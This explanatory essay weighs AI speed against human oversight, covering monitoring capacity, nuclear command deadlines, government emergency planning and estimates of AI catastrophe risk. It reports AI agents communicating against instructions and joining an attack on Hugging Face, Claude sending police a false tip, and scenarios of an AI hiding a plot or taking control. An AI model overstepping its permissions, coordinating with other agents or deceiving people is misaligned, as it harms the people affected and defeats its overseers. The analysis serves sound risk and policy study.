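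Finance also shows how long it can take to review an event afterwards. Regulators published their explanation of the flash crash almost five months later. Nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged a trader with market manipulation that investigators believed had contributed to it. Prices of US government bonds swung sharply on 15 October 2014, and the official report quoted in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* found no clear single cause. Markets can usually survive these delays because prices recover and exchanges can cancel trades, but a released pathogen would keep spreading during the investigation.

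### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

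At 60 actions an hour each, 700 agents would take 42,000 actions an hour, and checking them all would need 350 reviewers. So nobody could have supervised this test one action at a time. But the agents were not supposed to communicate, so a monitor could have treated any message between them as a warning without understanding it. With 1,200 agents involved, there were many such messages. The incident therefore seems to be a case of poor monitoring at least as much as of excessive speed. Dates alone cannot show whether a faster human response would have prevented the break-in.

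The other incident, also in July, was a single action by Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The company described this and similar cases publicly on 9 October.

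Speed explains almost none of that delay. A person could have filled in the same form in a few minutes, and someone reading a daily list of the websites the model contacted might have found the tip the next morning. However, slow detection matters more when agents are faster. If nobody noticed an agent's first mistake for two months, an agent working at 60 actions an hour would take more than 86,000 further actions in that time, and one working 100 times faster would take 8.6 million.

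### When AI changes faster than its safeguards

Overseers also have to keep up with changes to the AI systems themselves. Suppose a developer updates its agents every month but takes six months to test an update and improve the safeguards. This does not necessarily mean that the agents are getting further out of control.

Sienicki and Sienicki define the capability–control gap as the difference between what AI systems can do and what the available safeguards can handle. They show that AI can change faster than people respond without widening this gap, because the size of each change and each response matters as well as the timing. If every monthly update adds one unit of danger and every six-monthly response removes six, the gap rises and falls but does not grow over the years. If each response removes only four, the gap grows by two units every six months.

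The units are imaginary, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has a common scale for measuring capability and control. They add that existing restrictions may already cover a new ability, and that a developer can delay an update until the safeguards are ready. If an agent gets much better at writing computer viruses but has no way to send anything out, the danger that it will release one increases little. A gap between capability and control can still be dangerous without growing if it was too wide to begin with.

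This corrects arguments that rely on speed alone, but a slow response is risky even when the average gap stays constant. In the example, the danger builds to six units just before each response, and a disaster can happen at that peak. The developer needs safeguards strong enough for the worst month, which usually means putting them in place before the updates arrive.

### Giving people enough time to intervene

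Automated monitors can check actions as fast as agents take them. Machines already make urgent safety decisions. Sandberg notes that an airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, which leaves no time to ask the driver. But a bad research plan is much harder to recognise than a crash.

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of the actions in the earlier example, including 90% of the harmful ones. The same five reviewers would then see 90% of the harmful actions instead of 1%. But they would find it hard to stay alert, because only about one in 1,100 of the actions they saw would be harmful, or roughly one per reviewer every nine working hours.

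Adding a second monitor helps most if it makes different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, together they miss only 1%. If both are copies of the same model, they may miss the same 10%. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a milder problem with one AI system supervising another. Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, which lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic's offices. Those results did not show how the same system would behave at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

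Enforced delays give people time to review the actions that matter most. If one action in 1,000 is hard to reverse, the 1,000 agents take 60 such actions an hour. Ten reviewers could spend ten minutes on each while the agents did everything else at full speed. This is far better than giving every action a 30-second glance, which would take 500 people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes similar features that agent platforms have started to offer, such as letting people review a plan before the agent begins, flagging irreversible steps and letting people redirect an agent partway through.

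A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the action. It can do harm in an emergency, for example by holding back a software patch during an attack. A company that adds delays may lose business to one that does not, which is a reason for governments to consider legal speed limits.

Making actions reversible lets people correct mistakes at their own pace. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash. Many trades at badly depressed prices still stood because they fell within the 60% limit, and some traders had stopped trading during the crash partly because they could not tell which trades would later be cancelled. An AI agent can often work on a copy of a database so that a person can discard the changes, but no one can recall a recipe for a pathogen once it is published.

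Limits on permissions depend least on human speed, because they work when nobody is watching. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of an agent that can read a database but not change it. The agent cannot directly delete a record, however fast it runs, though people may still act on its bad advice. After the false tip and similar incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That prevents such mistakes during the tests but makes the tests less like customers' actual use of the models.

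Permissions and delays work well together for dangerous technologies that require physical work. A fast agent may take millions of steps to design a new organism, but somebody still has to order the DNA and grow the cells. If a laboratory lets the agent design the organism but not place orders, a person may have only a few decisions to make each week and can spend hours on each. Cyberattacks offer fewer of these natural stopping points because they need no deliveries.

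## How governments can respond within shorter deadlines

For the most dangerous technologies, a government usually decides which orders a laboratory may place and which delays a company must accept. But governments work to timetables that weren't designed for fast invention. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and brought it into force in August 2024. Lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and the Act still predates the widespread use of AI agents.

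MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in a decade, which would make it much harder for governments to respond in time. At that pace, negotiators who spent ten years on a treaty would see a century's worth of new technology before they finished.

| Process | Usual length | Technological change in that time at ten times the pace | Length needed to see no more change than now |
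|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a long treaty | 10 years | 100 years | 1 year |
| A US presidential term | 4 years | 40 years | 5 months |
| The EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 4 months | 33 years | 4 months |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same calculation to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, shortening it from 13 days to about 31 hours. John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In the actual crisis, Kennedy's advisers leaned towards air strikes at first and took most of a week to settle on a naval blockade. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more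 risks".

Crises get shorter when weapons, or the systems that command them, act faster. Faster invention makes treaties fall behind, but it would not shorten a crisis by itself. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, much of the pace depended on how quickly ships could cross the Atlantic and crews could build launch sites, and laboratories working ten times faster would not have sped up either.

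### Thirty minutes or five

Nuclear weapons already leave governments very little time to respond. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which Sandberg considers just about long enough for a call on the hotline. A missile takes about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

Suppose that confirming a warning takes ten minutes and sending an order takes five. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts confirmation to two minutes, they have 23. If the missile takes only five minutes to arrive, sending the order uses all of that time, so even instant confirmation would leave leaders no time to decide.

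Analysis also accounts for only part of the delay, because governments sometimes have to wait for evidence. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. Ground radar could not confirm this until any missiles would have come over the horizon several minutes later, and faster analysis would not have shortened that wait.

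The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that US early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. Whether this makes war less likely depends partly on whether commanders use the minutes saved to give leaders longer to think or plan to launch sooner.

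A government can avoid the deadline if enough of its weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive an attack, along with someone authorized to use them. Its leaders can then wait to see whether a warning is real. These preparations take years, but they help even when a missile's flight lasts only five minutes.

### Wargames at machine speed

In 2020 the research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study of conventional conflict that included a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much their systems did without human approval, and they used these settings to signal resolve. A commander whose machines will fire back automatically makes a more believable threat, but gives up the chance to hold fire. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

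RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. The game showed one way speed could cause a war, but a single exploratory game cannot show how likely that is. To find out, researchers would have to simulate many crises with both fast and slow machines. Findings from a conventional conflict also may not apply to a nuclear one.

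*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, but not how fast the AI acted.

In more recent games, AI models have been the players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and argued that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in such games. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models reflect, forecast and then act over many turns of a nuclear crisis. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, readers drew sweeping and opposite conclusions from his results, including that AI in military decision systems will inevitably create dangerous new routes to escalation.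 These games are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model playing a leader by itself is very different from an officer using a model's advice with five minutes left to decide.

### Agreements on nuclear command

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Traditional arms control has weakened since then. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). That year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without consensus. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still thinks states may find it easier to agree about AI in nuclear systems than about most other questions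 involving AI or nuclear weapons.

The 2024 principle of human launch authority would allow a president to approve a launch after 90 seconds, relying entirely on an AI system's summary. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards. States might require two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, or guarantee leaders a minimum time to decide. Compliance would be hard to verify because these rules concern software and procedures that every nuclear power keeps secret.

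A complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems could also have drawbacks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. A system that reliably recognised false alarms, for example, would be an obvious benefit.

### Deciding in advance

Governments can decide in advance how to respond to emergencies that would leave no time to deliberate. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures early and activate them as evidence comes in. They recommend emergency plans for severe disruption to employment, international instability and loss of control over AI systems. They also suggest working with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads.

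A prepared plan needs a trigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest choosing a clear starting point now, such as when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers.

Officials would have to decide what to count towards the 50% trigger. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite the company's figure that in August AI completed 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. Anthropic has therefore passed the trigger if officials count code, but not if they count research and development work. The research and development figure was 1% in March, so if it kept rising by five percentage points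 a month, it would pass 50% around January 2027.

A company that would have to slow down after passing the trigger has good reason to prefer the lower figure. The information may also be out of date. If AI were advancing ten times faster than before, two and a half years of progress at the old rate could happen between quarterly reports.

Even a well-timed plan may address the wrong danger. A market circuit breaker, for example, halts trading only under the conditions its designers specified. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the challenges of the following century. Plans that work against many threats, such as emergency powers to isolate a data centre, are therefore more likely to help than detailed plans for a single threat.

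### Slowing the fast system

Governments can also gain time by slowing the fast system down. Sandberg notes that they can set legal speed limits, such as delays on stock exchanges to discourage high-frequency trading. For AI development, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to have adequate safety measures before they continue, or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

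An exchange can slow all its traders at once, but no government controls every AI developer. Suppose one country limits its developers to doubling the ability of their systems once a year, while a rival's developers double theirs every six months. If they start level, the rival's systems will be eight times as capable after three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that rules to slow AI development would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they could favour countries that ignored them. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of verifying compliance before they negotiate an agreement.

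A leading country could instead build a long lead and use the extra time to proceed cautiously. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader might persuade others not to race by promising to share the benefits. If AI created enormous wealth, a guaranteed 80% of it would be worth more to the leader than an 80% chance of getting it all. They admit that it would be very hard to make such a promise believable.

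One proposal is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. If developers found more of the easy improvements now, fewer would remain for AI systems to find all at once, so the fastest period would be less extreme. But this would also bring the first dangerous systems forward, before governments had finished preparing. The proposal makes sense only if slowing the fastest period is worth more than the lost preparation time.

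Governments could misuse speed limits. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government hold back every company except one it favoured.

### Speeding up the government

Governments could try to keep up by using AI themselves. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best models available to the public. They recommended changing the rules on buying AI tools, agreeing on confidentiality terms with AI companies, and training staff before an emergency. They also proposed AI systems that check arguments, make forecasts and advise on policy.

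These tools would shorten some parts of lawmaking much more than others. If half of the 40 months that the EU spent on the AI Act went on research and drafting, doing that work ten times faster would cut the total to 22 months. Most of the remaining time would go on representatives arguing about what the law should do, and a government that automated this too would be using software to settle political disagreements.

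Sandberg expects automation to work best for routine, well-defined decisions. He warns that it could lead to "algocracy", meaning opaque decision-making with little legitimacy. Because automated procedures are quick and visibly useful, officials may also favour them over slower ones that need human judgement.

People trying to influence the government would also have AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that anyone could have the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and lobbyists. If a ministry used AI to read submissions ten times faster, it might also receive ten times as many, and reviewing them would take just as long.

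Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, doubts that governments should always try to get ahead of events. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people should have an impulse first and the government should then respond. This is a good argument about harms that a society can notice and repair, such as a badly designed product, but it is much less convincing for a leaked replicator, since the public might not get a second chance.

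### Paying for defences first

Sandberg thinks governments are unlikely to control the growth of technology in general, but they can influence which parts of it arrive first, an approach called differential technological development. For most governments, this would mainly mean deciding what to fund. Chan and colleagues list tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist, such as 100 million doses of a vaccine against a whole family of viruses. A company can then invest in the research knowing it will have a customer.

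Money may help most with the physical work that faster thinking doesn't speed up. In the earlier example, where thinking is ten times faster, a replicator arrives after three years and a shield after 14, including ten years of construction. If builders could do four years' worth of that construction while the designers were still working, the shield would be ready after ten years, and the defenceless period would fall from 11 years to seven.

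Officials would have to know which research is protective before subsidising it, and the mousepox experiment suggests that even the researchers cannot always tell. Work on how viruses escape the immune system could help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. Subsidising defence also does not stop another country from funding the weapon. Subsidies work best for things that are hard to turn into weapons, such as masks, ventilation and disease monitoring.

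### What can wait for superintelligence

If an aligned superintelligence could later do all this preparation better in an afternoon, much of today's effort would be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, spending more on the old methods only makes a difference until then.

Under one proposed test for deciding what to postpone, people should work on a problem now if it will arrive before superintelligence can help, or if the opportunity to solve it will have closed by then. They should also act now if early work could bring that help sooner, improve it, or get it to the people who need it. Other problems can mostly wait.

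Governments can leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to come late in the period of rapid progress and see limited value in preparing for it now, although they want at least some people to develop expertise. This reverses the priorities of the 1990s, when Yudkowsky wanted to build AI quickly because he expected a nanotechnological war. Governments cannot delay preparing for highly destructive technologies that arrive earlier, building defences against cyberattacks and engineered disease, or making agreements about existing nuclear weapons.

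Some opportunities to address a problem disappear well before the problem arrives. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might sign because neither knows who will win, but that reason disappears once one of them has won. It also takes years to establish treaties and new institutions or to replace the people who hold power, and superintelligence might not speed these up much.

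The test depends on knowing the order in which technologies will arrive, which people have often got wrong. If nanotechnology came before aligned superintelligence, a government that had waited would have no shield and few people who knew how to build one. Leaders might also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials already choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology, even though impartial experts are available.

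### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People who ask a superintelligence for advice still make the decision themselves. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give up making such decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

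Mills connected this view with remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

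Other leaders rejected any general transfer of power, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Ball told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

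Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his view that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposed AI governing society, but distinguished this from AI doing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted meaningful human supervision when AI systems build their successors, because their abilities might otherwise grow faster than people could control.

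Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman reportedly agreed with this criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks. Axios, which published Mills's articles, stood by its reporting.

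Amodei, Altman and Wang have all said that people should govern, so the two sides are closer than their argument suggests. They say less about what to do when people are too slow. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, because braking for a pedestrian doesn't affect how a country is run. It is less clear for a missile-defence system that has five minutes to respond. Shooting down a missile is a task, but if the system also fires back, it may start a war on behalf of everyone in the country. The shorter the deadline, the more political decisions a government may end up making in advance, when it chooses the system's settings.

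### Deadlines in current law

By late 2026, California, New York and the European Union all had laws covering advanced AI. Each law sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents, but only the EU's also sets a deadline for the authorities.

| Law | Deadline for the company to report | Deadline for the authorities to act |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
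| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act (2024), for high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 7 days after the report |

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed its main obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Seven days is quick for a regulator, but an agent running at 100 times human speed would do almost two years of human thinking in that time. None of the three laws limits how fast AI systems may improve.

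Chan and colleagues also find that existing reporting rules either poorly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which measurements to report. A government relying on these rules might not learn that the conditions for triggering its emergency plan had been met.

The reporting deadlines are counted only from when a company becomes aware of an incident. If a dangerous incident took two months to be discovered, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police did, even a 24-hour deadline would leave the authorities uninformed for weeks.

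## How researchers have estimated these risks

Governments could better choose between a speed limit on AI, a vaccine stockpile and an emergency plan if they knew how likely each disaster is and how much AI's speed adds to the danger. Some researchers have asked experts for probabilities. Others have broken possible catastrophes into steps and examined each step. Both groups have learned more about whether AI could cause a catastrophe than about how much its speed adds to the risk.

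### The Oxford poll of 2008

In July 2008, people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford answered an informal survey about disasters that might happen before 2100. Their median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19%, as Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. They also gave separate estimates for particular causes:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
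|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

In the survey responses, nanotechnology weapons and AI tied as the most likely causes of extinction. The median probability given for AI killing a billion people was the same as for AI causing extinction, so respondents apparently expected an AI disaster that large to leave no survivors. They may have thought that people would have no time to respond, or that a hostile system would keep going until everyone was dead, but the survey did not ask for reasons. One person worried about AI's speed and another worried about its goals could both have answered 5%.

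People who travel to a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most experts are. Bostrom (2013) acknowledged in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the respondents might not represent the wider expert community. The survey report leaves out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and does not state how many people took part. It warns of unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when shown a list of ways it could happen.

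### Later polls and tournaments

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. That included one in ten from misaligned AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. Nanotechnology no longer had a separate figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to improve such estimates by making people defend them. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes one group of specialists in the risks and another of "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median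 AI specialist gave 3%.

Individual answers differed far more. A comment on the forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* puts the 5th percentile at about 0.0001% and the 95th at 37%, nearly 400,000 times higher. By mid-2025 the organisers could check 38 short-term forecasts, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

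More recent polls differ in their respondents and questions. Several include permanent disempowerment, where people survive but lose control of their future for good.

| People answering | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
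| Attendees of a summit on existential security, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the Harvard audience and the AI researchers partly to self-selection, since the audience had chosen to attend. The question's wording and answer options also differed, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

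Personal estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Marcus Williams reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At a constant annual risk, that is 33% a year, compared with about 0.06% a year for the 2008 poll's 5% for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people mean different things by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

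One recent survey comes closer to measuring the effect of pace. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. For many questions, forecasters had to assume a particular scenario for AI progress, which let the organisers partly identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

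But rapid progress also means more capable systems at any given date. If someone gives a higher risk in a rapid scenario, their answer doesn't show whether they were thinking of what the systems could do, how little time people would have had to prepare, or how fast the systems would act.

The wording of a question can also change what a forecast means. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, readers thanked the institute for correcting its description of a question that involved predicting other people's answers. Someone who thinks slow progress is 60% likely might expect everyone on the panel to choose it. They would then answer 60% if asked how likely slow progress is, and 100% if asked what share of the panel would choose it.

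### Whether AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, doubted that such forecasts were very useful for policy. He instead worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

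RAND researchers thought that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone it reached, but to cause extinction the attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's conclusion that it could not rule this scenario out.

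The heating scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. A few hundred million tonnes of very strong greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, although the RAND team was unsure how AI would help anyone make them.

In all these scenarios, the AI system would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, and a way to keep running without people. It would also need to win people's help and keep its actions hidden for long enough. In the study, time matters most for staying hidden. If secret factories could make ten million tonnes of the gases a year, and investigators had a 10% chance of discovering them each year, making 300 million tonnes would take 30 years and the plot would have about a 4% chance of staying hidden. If better planning tripled production, it would take ten years and the chance would rise to 35%. Thinking faster would help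 the AI system only if it made the factories more productive or the plot easier to hide.

The study did not analyse nanotechnology, so it leaves out the case where a fast mind might gain the most. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, raised a different objection, that an AI system can take over without killing everyone. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction over any length of time.

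A commenter replied that the critics should name a method RAND had missed. That is a reasonable request, but it does not answer the point about control, because RAND studied only extinction. If a takeover came first, speed might decide who won it but have no effect on an extinction centuries later.

### Following a failure to its end

Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent loss of control as an existential outcome in its own right, alongside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Their failure-mode analysis traces how an initial failure could lead to each outcome and which safeguards would have to fail along the way. They give no probability of extinction, but they set out the parts that an estimate would need:

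P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is any of the three outcomes, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. Suppose C has a probability of 10%, Q is 80%, and there is a 3% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without such a catastrophe. The probability of E is then 10% × 20% + 3%, or 5%. More than half of that risk would come from gradual loss of control, which a poll about extinction alone might miss.

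Speed could affect each part differently. A fast attack would leave less time to intervene, which could raise P(C). Recovery would depend more on surviving food supplies, skills and institutions than on speed. A government might also hand decisions to fairly slow AI systems over many years, until it could no longer take them back.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that accelerating AI progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. This is right, but it does not show how much acceleration adds to the risk. Driving fast, for example, makes a crash more likely even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

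The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses AI-assisted research as a possible cause of faster progress, but emphasises that the size of the effect is uncertain. It also describes an "evaluation gap" between what tests show before a system's release and how useful or risky the system is in practice. Faster progress could widen that gap by leaving testers less time with each model. Since the report came out, METR has estimated that AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at one leading company. This estimate narrows the uncertainty somewhat, but does not give a probability of catastrophe.

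### The steps to a fast catastrophe

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, makes time part of the definition. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) calls a step fast if it takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks, and slow if it takes months or years. Slightly condensed, his path to a fast catastrophe requires the following:

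- Someone creates a superintelligent system.
- The system already knows enough to cause a catastrophe, or it learns enough quickly.
- It quickly uses that knowledge to gain control of something dangerous.
- Its knowledge and control together are enough to cause the catastrophe.
- It quickly puts them to harmful use.

One slow step can block this path. Luuk thinks the path is most plausible if a dangerous system already exists behind weak protection, or if the attacker can do everything on computers. If the attacker must first invent a physical technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, he expects experiments to take months or years. The catastrophe could still happen, but people would have more time to notice and stop it.

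Luuk tested part of the argument with a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries among many hypotheses. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful. The chance that a test produces something useful is therefore

π = β + (1 − β) × r

If 10% of the hypotheses are useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests and one with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19%, so the better agent makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches but never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

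Every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. An agent that always picked the best hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each took 100. Luuk also added delays for authorisation at important steps. In the digital case, these delays cut the advantage of the agent with β = 0.9 over the one with β = 0.1 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The better agent wastes less time on useless tests, so compulsory waiting makes up a much larger share of its total time than of the other agent's.

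The limit of nine depends on Luuk's choice of 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. If that researcher picked the best hypothesis only once in a thousand tries, the limit would be 900. The agents also test one hypothesis at a time and, as Luuk acknowledges, cannot gain knowledge by reasoning alone. A real superintelligence might run many tests at once or skip some. The finding that unavoidable tests cause delay is more reliable, and Amdahl's law leads to much the same conclusion.

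The simulation holds testing time fixed, varies how well agents choose, and assumes that every agent chooses instantly. It therefore measures the value of better judgement but not of faster thinking.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Polls that ask about nanotechnology and AI separately have another problem, because a superintelligent system might use nanotechnology as its weapon. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, seven of which end in extinction:

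| Cause of extinction | Futures | Entered under AI | Entered under nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system uses nanotechnology | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| An AI system uses something else | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| People use nanotechnology without AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Adding the two headings gives 10%, but the true risk is 7%, because the three futures in the first row appear twice. The correct sum is

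P(AI or nanotechnology) = P(AI) + P(nanotechnology) − P(both)

The 2008 poll also gave 5% for AI and 5% for nanotechnology weapons. If respondents counted AI-enabled nanotechnology in both categories, the combined risk could be from 5% to 10%. The poll's category for deaths in all wars, which had a median of 4%, may also overlap with nanotechnology weapons.

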